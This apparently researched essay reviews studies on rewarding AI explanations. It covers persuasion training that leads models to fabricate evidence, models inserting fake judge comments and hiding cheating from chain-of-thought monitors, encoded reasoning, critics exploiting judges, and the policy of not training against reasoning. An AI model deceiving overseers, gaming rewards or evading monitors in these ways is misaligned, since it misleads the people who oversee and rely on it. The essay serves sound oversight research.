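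The percentages are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered 92% to 95% of the reading questions correctly when shown the whole passage, so a current model trained on this task would have little to gain from arguing for wrong answers. The incentive is more likely to matter on problems that the model itself often gets wrong and its judge can't check. Stronger models face such problems too, and could probably write better false arguments about them. Nobody has repeated the human study with a current model and a reward model that sees the evidence.

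### Rewarding a change of belief

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion openly. They built a game from criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model, the sender, plays the prosecutor and sees a list of evidence. Another, the receiver, decides how likely it is to convict and sees only what the sender tells it. After three messages, the sender earns

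reward = final belief − initial belief

plus a small bonus for using the right format. Belief is the receiver's stated probability of conviction. The reward is the same whether or not the evidence supports a conviction.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. Against a stubborn receiver, whose belief started at 0.1, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so after training the receiver was almost certain to convict in nearly every case.

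Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, a sender claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, though the evidence didn't say so. After training against a stubborn receiver, nearly all games contained false information, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, a house sale and nutrition advice.

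Wei and colleagues sorted the senders' tactics into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned strategies. The tactics most strongly associated with large shifts included false information, misrepresentation of real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the receiver what to believe), but also some acceptable ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward gave the model no reason to tell the truth when a lie worked as well, though it didn't favour lying as such.

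Some of the fabrications were unintentional. The researchers extracted the false claims and asked the senders whether each was true. Later versions of a sender labelled more of the same false claims as true than earlier versions, so training had made it worse at recognising them. Senders also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. An overseer may therefore learn little by asking a persuasive model whether it is sure.

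The receiver was a language model, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may react differently. One of the phrases that became more common was a plain instruction to update a belief, which probably wouldn't persuade a human juror. They also didn't test whether the effect extends to much larger models, but they cite a benchmark in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. This suggests that scale doesn't remove the tendency, but it doesn't show what training Opus 5 on persuasion would do.

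### Penalising the lies

The remedy that worked best has three parts. The prompt lists the permitted and forbidden strategies. Before reinforcement learning, the sender imitates 614 games in which GPT-5.4-mini used no forbidden strategy. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model that can see the evidence applies a penalty:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

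The first two parts weren't enough without the penalty. They reduced misconduct at first, but it returned as training continued. The sender's private reasoning showed that it knew which strategies were forbidden, and it used them anyway. With the penalty, the improvement lasted for the full 200 steps:

| Training with the penalty | Fall in forbidden strategies (4B, 8B) | Rise in belief shift (4B, 8B) |
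|---|---|---|
| Without clean examples | 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
| With examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

The penalty also made the models less persuasive. Without it, the belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Most of the fall in misconduct came from a drop in coercion, while false and distorted claims were harder to remove. That is a poor outcome for an overseer, who can notice coercion more easily than false claims.

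The formula may partly explain why. Suppose an honest argument raises the receiver's belief from 0.1 to 0.4 and earns a reward of 0.3. An argument with an invented witness raises it to 0.8, a shift of 0.7, and still earns 0.4 after the 0.3 penalty. The sender can then invent five more witnesses without increasing the penalty, which depends on the number of kinds of strategy used, not the number of lies. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, as long as the judge caught the claims. The same judge model also measured misconduct after training, so part of the fall could reflect tactics that it fails to notice.

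Even with a better penalty, a sender could mislead the receiver using only true statements. None of the 11 forbidden strategies covers leaving out evidence that favours the defendant, just as the hospital's model could leave out warnings without saying anything false. A better penalty would also still allow several strategies that have little to do with understanding, such as applying time pressure and presenting information that confirms what someone already believes.

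The other problem is that the judge needs the evidence. A historical trial comes with a complete list of evidence, so a model can check each claim against it. A hospital could check claims about a patient's records in the same way, but not the claim that a faint shadow on a scan suggests cancer.

Wei and colleagues also trained the sender to recognise fabricated claims. It became almost perfect at this but used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Teaching a model to tell true claims from false ones doesn't help if false claims still earn more reward.

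### Reasons for and against

A different approach is to change what the explanation contains. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*) compared five ways of presenting an answer to people who couldn't easily check it. They asked high-school graduates, 25 in each condition, to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

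Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
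| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Arguments for and against misled people least on both measures. With the made-up stakes in the hospital example, an overseer who judged like these readers would lose 0.33 per decision after seeing both sides, 0.49 after seeing a one-sided argument, and 0.54 after seeing only the answer. Rejecting every proposal would be better than all three, since it loses nothing.

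The advantage is too small to rely on. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a seven-point gap. Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but readers of the full reasoning were equally accurate, at 60.4%. They also say the other explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument clearly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, and that difference was small too.

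The two-sided format did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. With it, they judged 64% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, readers of the full reasoning did slightly better than readers of the two-sided format (58.9% against 56.7%). If that pattern is real, arguments on both sides help most when the reader knows enough to weigh them. An overseer whose AI knows far more than she does may not know enough to do that.

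People's sense of having understood was a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. When readers found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A reward based on whether readers found the reasoning helpful would therefore have favoured the cases they judged less accurately. The pattern was reversed for the two-sided explanations, where readers judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the explanations helpful and 51% when they didn't.

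Nobody trained a model to write two-sided explanations, which give the case for and against an answer. If a model were rewarded when readers accepted its answer, it could satisfy the format by raising a weak objection and then answering it. The training would need to reward the model for making the case against the answer as strong as the case for it.

### Why some training helped readers and some misled them

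Kirchner and colleagues also trained their helpful model to convince a judge, but its solutions became easier for people to check. The clearest difference from the persuasion experiments is that the model's reward depended partly on whether its answers were right. In a small pilot without that condition, they found no clear benefit for people.

A comprehension test can reward a model for convincing people of something false, depending on where the test's correct answers come from. Suppose the hospital's model wrongly rates a harmless lesion as 90% likely to be cancer, and the test asks the physician how likely cancer is. If her answer is scored against the model's own estimate, the model gets the most reward by convincing her of its mistake, but if it is scored against the biopsy result, convincing her lowers the reward. A prediction test falls between these two cases because its correct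 answers are facts about the model, not about the patient.

When developers don't know the right answers, a judge who can check claims partly substitutes for an answer key. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the preference model had no answer key, but accuracy rose once it could see the passage. The model being trained gained access to the passage at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge. Checks that cover only part of a task give limited protection. In the programming task, the reward covered two easy tests, and the trained model learned to write wrong programs that passed tests of that kind.

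Time pressure by itself matters less than whether readers can check what they are told. Kirchner and colleagues' readers had only 45 seconds, far less than the three minutes in the reading task, but a short maths solution contains everything needed to check it. Reading a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, so people with three minutes had to take much of the argument on trust. The reward for judgements of arguments also came from people who had no time limit but couldn't read the whole story, so more time would not have let them check quotations against the missing pages.

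All three conditions are likely to be unfavourable at the hospital. The physician has a few minutes per case, she can't see everything the model detects in a scan, and it may take months to find out whether the decision was right, although developers could delay the reward until then.

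## Which test designs hold up better under training?

Developers can change the test even when they can't give the physician more time or let her see what the model sees. Each design below makes at least one of the five routes to a false score harder, but none blocks all five. Researchers have tested each design under training, but only against some of the routes.

### Choosing the questions after the explanation

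If a quiz never changes, the model learns which facts come up. Suppose a physician might need any of 40 facts about a treatment, and the quiz always tests the same five. An explanation can score 100% by including only those five. If the developers instead choose five of the 40 facts at random after the model submits its explanation, the same explanation scores 12.5% on average. The expected score is now the share of the 40 facts that the explanation covers, so the model has to cover more of them to raise it.

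But all 40 facts count equally, so leaving out a dangerous drug reaction lowers the score by 2.5 points, the same as leaving out the colour of the tablets. Developers could draw questions about serious risks more often if they knew which risks were serious, but the pool would still have no questions about hazards that nobody has thought of.

Revealing the test questions only after the model has given its explanation also makes leaking harder, because the model doesn't know which answer to leak. ALMANACS uses this idea only for evaluation. Macina and colleagues used it in training, and their tutor gave away the solution less often when the test used a new problem than when it repeated the tutored one.

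A new question can also show whether a reader has learned something about the subject or has only accepted one claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with people who read arguments between two AI models about little-known technologies. In one example, the models argue over whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or focused on exploratory research. The reader is then asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance.

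### A gate instead of a penalty

Developers who want to discourage false or leaking explanations can subtract something for each fault or make the whole reward depend on passing a check:

penalty: reward = score − λ × number of faults found

gate: reward = score if the explanation passes every check, and a fixed low value if it fails any

The difference matters when a lie earns a high reward. In the earlier courtroom example, an honest argument earned 0.3, while one with an invented witness earned 0.7, or 0.4 after a penalty of 0.3, which is still more than the honest argument. Under a gate like Macina and colleagues', a failed explanation earns −0.2. If the judge catches the lie with probability p, lying earns 0.7 − 0.9p on average, which is less than 0.3 once p is above about 44%.

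A penalty of 0.9 would have the same effect in this case. But to set it, the developers would need to know in advance how much a lie could raise the score. A gate doesn't require this, because it takes away the whole score, however large.

The best evidence for gates under training comes from Macina and colleagues' tutor, which gave away the solution about half as often with gates as without them. A gate's usefulness depends on the judge that applies it. If the judge rejects true claims because they are unfamiliar, the model will learn to avoid those claims.

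Gates also give no credit for partial improvement, so an explanation with one small error gets the same score as one with ten. Many training methods reinforce whichever attempts at a case did better than the others, so when every attempt fails the gate, the model learns nothing from that case. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness gate had a different problem, since it seems to have let the verifier judge solutions by their style.

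### Several different test-takers

A trick that works on one test-taker may fail on another, so developers can score each explanation with several. Which explanation ranks higher can then depend on how they combine the scores. Suppose an honest explanation raises the accuracy of three simulated physicians by 10 points each, while a trick raises one physician's by 45 points and the others' by nothing. The trick ranks higher if developers use the average gain (15 points against 10), but the honest explanation ranks higher if they use the smallest gain (10 points against 0).

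If the reward is the lowest score, it depends on the weakest reader, so the model may simplify its explanations until they no longer help an expert. The lowest of several noisy scores is also partly due to bad luck. Using the lowest score also doesn't catch a trick that works on all of the test-takers, or a leaked answer, which any of them can read.

The test-takers must make different mistakes from one another, because repeating a single judge reduces random noise but leaves its biases in place. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one judge model mark each solution eight times and averaged the verdicts, and the model in training still learned to fool the judge. Ensembles, which combine several reward models, do somewhat better. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues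 whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Carro and colleagues compared panels of three to seven judges but did not train any model against them. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after they read a debate. No kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of language models, even with more judges.

Discussion sometimes made the judges' answers worse. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, they switched from wrong to right more often. It therefore seems safer to choose test-takers that differ from one another and to record their answers before they confer.

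### Scoring decisions by their consequences

The overseer's approval can mislead because she gives it before she knows how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected feedback after the outcome instead. Their reasoning is that the usual rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the AI can inflate those expectations:

immediate rating: the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation

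hindsight rating: the benefit of her choice, given outcomes that the conversation can't affect

The AI can still raise the hindsight rating by helping her choose well, but false hopes no longer earn anything.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, while the shopper had to ask. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and rated the service. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product met its requirement. The researchers also computed the true utility of each choice:

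- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement: −1
- buying a suitable product: the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one case, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three options had it, although neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of them did.

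Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, but its immediate ratings were about the same as the second chatbot's. This is strong evidence for rewarding good decisions instead of good impressions, because it comes from real people using models that had been through the training. The task was simple, though, with only ten shopping scenarios, a few fixed questions to choose from, and replies that the chatbots had written beforehand.

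In principle, scoring outcomes also makes most of the other ways of gaming the test less effective. Leaving out a hazard, stating a tested answer or recommending biopsies by age would raise the reward only if it led to better decisions. Developers would still have to worry about the quirks of any simulated user making those decisions.

The largest gap is the lack of feedback on options that people turn down. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If developers trained a chatbot on such feedback, it would never be penalized for talking people out of good purchases. Similarly, a rejected biopsy at the hospital gives no result, and a missed cancer may not show for months.

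Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but somebody has to know what the outcome would be. For the shopping task, the researchers had a table of every product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can contain errors and still remove the incentive to deceive, because the AI's words don't affect those outcomes. They are right about deception, but if the simulation wrongly treats a drug as safe, training will still reward the model for recommending it.

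### An opponent who argues the other side

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner. If an explanation leaves out a hazard or makes a false claim, the opponent has a reason to say so. In Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations, by contrast, there was no reward for making a strong case against the answer.

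Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves and also found that judges became more accurate. Their debaters answered two-choice reading questions and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

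Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate protects against reward hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the comparison runs, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured the solution. In the debate runs, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Neither reward used the correct answers.

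Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, these comments didn't become common, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
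|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The main weakness is that the critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but the limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They expect training with debate to produce critics that exploit the judge by default. A similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

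Instructions didn't keep the critic honest either. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did at first, but by late in training it rarely did. At the hospital, a critic with this reward would object to nearly every biopsy, so the physician could no longer treat an objection as a warning.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and made unfounded claims about errors, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge, but the solver's writing also became more aggressive, with bold type, capitals and accusations.

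In another test, the critic was rewarded for convincing the judge of whichever side was true. It learned this slowly, although in a separate test the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge therefore seems to be part of the reason for the slow learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers.

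All of these judges were language models, and Kenton and colleagues scored only final answers, so these results don't show that the solutions became easier for people to follow. Carro and colleagues tested people with untrained debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when a single model argued for one answer. The rise is encouraging, but 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Weaker models benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by about 6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by about 6.

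Kenton and colleagues found that asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions did not make up for the lack of a critic. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions. This is a reason for caution about reward schemes based on ranking, such as one modelled on Barlevy and Neal's, although that scheme would rank explanations by readers' test results, not by a judge's preference.

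### Showing the judge what drove the answer

A judge who reads only the explanation can't tell whether it describes the real reasons for the answer. Ferreira and colleagues showed how this encourages concealment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with the solutions included and told it not to use them. A reward model then picked the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model scored correct answers higher and admissions lower, so it favoured responses that used the solution without admitting it.

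The remedy is to run the model again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, the information probably influenced it. The researchers then add a sentence to the response saying that the model used the forbidden solution, and the reward model scores the result. They tried two versions of this method. In one, they added the sentence whenever the answer changed. In the other, they added it only when the original answer was the one that the forbidden information favoured.

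They trained models on the resulting preferences for the maths task and for a second task, in which the model had to choose "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about a profession. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information and the explanation didn't admit it. With the larger of two reward models, the results were:

| | Unfaithful, maths | Unfaithful, pronouns |
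|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Sentence added whenever the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Sentence added only when the information favoured the answer | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The evidence clearly helped with pronouns but did little for maths. When the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses instead of the answer from a single response, the best version reduced unfaithful maths explanations by only about 1.4 points.

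The added sentence appears whether or not the explanation already admits to using the forbidden information, so an honest explanation gains little over a dishonest one. Training mainly discourages using that information at all. This suits a rule against stereotypes, but a physician may need to be told about an influence that nobody has forbidden.

Developers also have to know which influence to remove. A hospital could rerun its model on a scan without the label showing which ward it came from, but only if someone suspected the label mattered. Ferreira and colleagues call the need for good altered inputs a core challenge, and suggest that language models could help produce them.

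### Rewarding the link between reasoning and answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, do without an outside judge for part of the reward. They reward the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which measures how much the reasoning tells one about the output beyond what the prompt already does:

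I(O; Z | X) = average of log [p(o | z, x) / p(o | x)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning and o is the output. p(o | z, x) is the probability of that output after that reasoning, and p(o | x) is its probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. If the output doesn't depend on the reasoning, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero.

To estimate this, the researchers have the model respond to each prompt 16 times. They then check how likely each output would be after its own reasoning, compared with the average over all 16:

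reward for response i = log p(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [average over k of p(oᵢ | zₖ, x)]

(They also divide this by the length of the output and cap it.)

Suppose the hospital's model writes four pieces of reasoning about a patient. It is 90% likely to recommend a biopsy after two of them and 10% likely after the other two. The average is 50%, so recommending a biopsy after one of the first two gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. The reward would be 0 if the reasoning were so vague that the probability was 50% every time, but also if the probability was 90% every time. Good reasoning therefore gets no reward when the model always reaches the same answer.

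This is a kind of explanation-transfer metric in which the model that writes the explanation also takes the test. No judge rates the answer, so the score depends less on one judge's quirks. Claiming that an answer is correct, or making it longer, doesn't by itself make it easier to predict from the reasoning. A stock phrase that appears in every response also tends to cancel out because it affects both parts of the formula.

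It doesn't check that the reasoning is true or that anyone else can follow it. A monitor is a model that reads another model's reasoning to look for misconduct. Anwar and colleagues prove that some mutual information is necessary, but not sufficient, for a monitor to do better than it would with the prompt alone.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs that had to pass two visible tests, with a third test hidden. The model could cheat by writing code that worked only for the visible tests. It also earned a reward when a monitor read its reasoning and detected no cheating. It cheated less at first, but after about 400 steps it learned to hide its cheating from the monitor and started cheating again. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the model stopped cheating during training, and the monitor remained accurate.

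Another language model rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, from 0 to 4. Adding the new reward to training against the monitor raised the average rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on the programming task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on a task that involved translating mathematical statements into formal code.

The obvious way to game this reward is to state the answer in the reasoning. To test whether a model would do this, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that contained at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge model flagged deliberate gaming in only 0.9% of cases, and the researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, but the increase in repeated answers suggests treating that conclusion with more caution.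 The estimated mutual information also rose, from 0.051 to 0.064, though completeness fell only slightly.

They suggest that copying is hard partly because the model writes its reasoning before it has settled on an answer. This would not prevent copying by a separate explainer, such as Kim and Lee's translator, which already has the answer when it starts to write.

A more serious problem is that a model can score very well by writing its reasoning in a code that only it can interpret. The researchers looked for this by rewarding small models when they solved equations that a monitor predicted they would fail to solve. In one of five runs with the smaller model, the reasoning became heavily encoded and had by far the highest mutual information, although the model also stopped solving the equations. Anwar and colleagues point out that scoring the reasoning with another model's probabilities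 would discourage such codes, but the reward would then depend on an outside reader again.

Their follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), limits how far the model may change the output it gives after the same reasoning, which discourages it from giving that reasoning a new private meaning. During training, the weight on this limit rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, which places the method between a fixed penalty and a gate. It also concentrates the reward on the less informative reasoning, which worked better than rewarding the average.

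The researchers started from a model that had learned to hide its cheating on the programming task:

| | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

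Without the limit, about 69% of programs neither worked nor cheated successfully, so training had mostly replaced cheating with failure. With the limit, that share was about 25%, and nearly half of the programs were correct. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "trained" means that researchers tested the design while training a model on the score, "evaluated" means that they tested it without such training, and "argued" means that the only support is reasoning. A dash means that the design does little to address that route.

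| Design | Covering only tested facts | Leaking answers | Persuading | Becoming easier to predict | Exploiting the test-taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen afterwards | Argued | Trained: some help | Evaluated: unclear | – | – |
| Truth or leakage gate | – | Trained: some help | Argued | – | – |
| Several different test-takers | – | – | Evaluated: mixed | – | Trained: some help |
| Scoring by consequences | Argued | Argued | Trained: helped | Argued | – |
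| Opponent | Argued | – | Trained: helped, with word limits | – | Trained: mixed, since critics exploit the judge |
| Causal evidence for the judge | – | – | Trained: mixed | – | – |
| Mutual-information reward | Trained: helped | Trained: copying rose when the model knew the reward | – | Trained: needs a limit on changes | Trained: helped, but private codes are possible |

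## Should a comprehension test be a reward, or be kept as a check?

When a developer trains a model on any of these test designs, a higher score isn't enough to show that the model's explanations improved, so the developer needs another way to check. Some researchers would still train on the test, some would never do so, and others would train on some tests and keep the rest as checks. Most of their arguments are about a model's chain of thought rather than the explanations it gives an overseer, so not all of them apply here.

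### The case for training on the test

Hase and Potts's method, CST, rewards reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answers. Their best argument for it is that the alternatives improve faithfulness less. Prompting gave smaller gains, even when Hase and Potts described the test to the model or had it reason for longer. Before training, larger models were no more faithful than small ones, so developers can't expect scale alone to fix the problem. Larger models did gain more from the training.

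A second argument is that other rewards shape a model's explanations even if it was never trained on a comprehension test. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which makes a model cheaper to run. A judge model then rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48, although the reward had nothing to do with readers. Training with their mutual-information reward recovered 56% of the drop and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

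They conclude that developers should train for monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning) as deliberately as they train for good behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of reward. Two monitors then read parts of its reasoning on harmful requests and predicted whether its response would be safe. On one benchmark, the monitors' balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe responses equally, rose from 61% to 70% for one and from 64% to 75% for the other. Neither monitor supplied any of the reward, so these gains are more convincing than a rise in the trained score would be. Gains on two other benchmarks were smaller.

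The same work also gives reasons for caution. Anwar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains. On ethical questions, their own training roughly doubled the length of the reasoning, but the share of responses with any passage that measurably changed the answer rose only from 15% to 18%, which could be chance. They also acknowledge that a training objective can't guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

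### The case for never training on it

The opposing argument is that training models on the quiz can make their scores less useful to developers. In a made-up example, half of all candidate models explain well. Before any training on the quiz, 90% of the good explainers and 10% of the bad ones score above 90%, so a model with a high score has a 90% chance of being a good explainer. After training, 95% of both groups score that high, so a model with a high score has only a 50% chance of being a good explainer, the same as a candidate picked at random. Low scores have also almost disappeared, so developers can no longer use the quiz to spot bad explainers.

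This can happen even if training improves the average explanation. The objection is that developers can no longer tell when training has made an explanation worse.

Laboratories have applied this argument mainly to models' step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. Rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfies a monitor can make the reasoning less informative. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, therefore say automated graders should not see this reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment.

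OpenAI had given its reasons by the end of 2024, in statements quoted in *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. It hoped to monitor a model's reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users, and thought this would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". Similarly, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its published account of the model's testing, to say that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought.

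The rule has proved hard to keep. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such accident. The critique argues that this considerably reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as a sign of its intentions. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the reasoning changed.

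The rule also does little to solve the physician's problem. OpenAI said in the same early statement that it didn't want to show users an unaligned chain of thought, so she may never see the text that the rule protects. Ordinary RLHF already rewards the text she does see for winning approval. A laboratory could leave the reasoning ungraded and still train the explanation to persuade her. Refusing to use comprehension tests as rewards wouldn't remove that pressure.

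### Training on some tests and keeping others back

The third position accepts that a test stops working as a warning once a model is trained on it, and keeps a separate test for that purpose. Neal's proposal for separate assessments gives schools the same option. For AI, the clearest supporting experiment concerns probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty, and the researchers kept updating those probes during training. They then fitted new probes from scratch and tested them on 250 fresh examples of each class.

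The new probes worked almost as well as probes did on the original models. They scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers present this as evidence against calling such training the "most forbidden technique", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The result shows that a property can stay detectable after developers have trained against one detector for it, but not that a comprehension test would keep working in the same way. A fresh probe learns from labelled examples taken from the newly trained model, and it reads internal activity that isn't written for a reader. A physician sees only what the model tells her and has no labelled examples of its latest evasions.

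OpenAI currently follows a version of the third position, training on what models do and using their reasoning as a check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The explanation that a user reads could be treated similarly, with one kind of test in the reward and another kept out of it. The separation wouldn't be complete, because the same model writes the reasoning and the explanation, and training one can affect the other.

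Some of the choices are easy because training needs so many scores. The small training run described earlier needs 128,000, which only an automatic test can supply. An audit in which physicians review real proposals is far too slow to serve as the reward, so developers lose little by keeping it as a check.

Outcome data is the harder case. Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings were among the best rewards in the previous section because they came close to the target decision, and outcomes would make a very good audit for the same reason. A hospital could train on some of its past cases and audit with the rest. This protects against a model that has merely memorised the training cases, but not against gaps common to both sets, such as the missing results for patients who never had the biopsy.

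### What the audit has to measure

An audit should measure the target decision, which at the hospital means the share of harmful proposals that physicians approve and the share of good ones they reject. A single accuracy figure can obscure a rise in one share if the other falls, as it nearly did when the model judges became more willing to accept every answer. The developers should also track how accurate the model's own recommendations are and how many cases it declines, because it can raise the score it is trained on by simplifying its behaviour or avoiding hard cases.

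In an easier audit, a reviewer who already knows the hazards counts how many of them the explanations reveal, so no physician has to make a decision. But a hazard mentioned in the last line of a long paragraph counts as revealed even if a busy physician would miss it. Auditors could do this count often and occasionally check whether physicians act on the warnings.

Both versions depend on someone knowing the hazards. Auditors can plant only cases whose hazards they know, and the quiz writers may have thought of the same ones. Following up approved treatments would uncover other hazards, but it would take months. The audit therefore needs cases from a different source than the training test, preferably written by different people.

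The check also needs different judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the evaluators in that model's safety assessment were mostly from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims only that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. The same problem would arise if one language model wrote the quiz, took it in training, and then audited the result.

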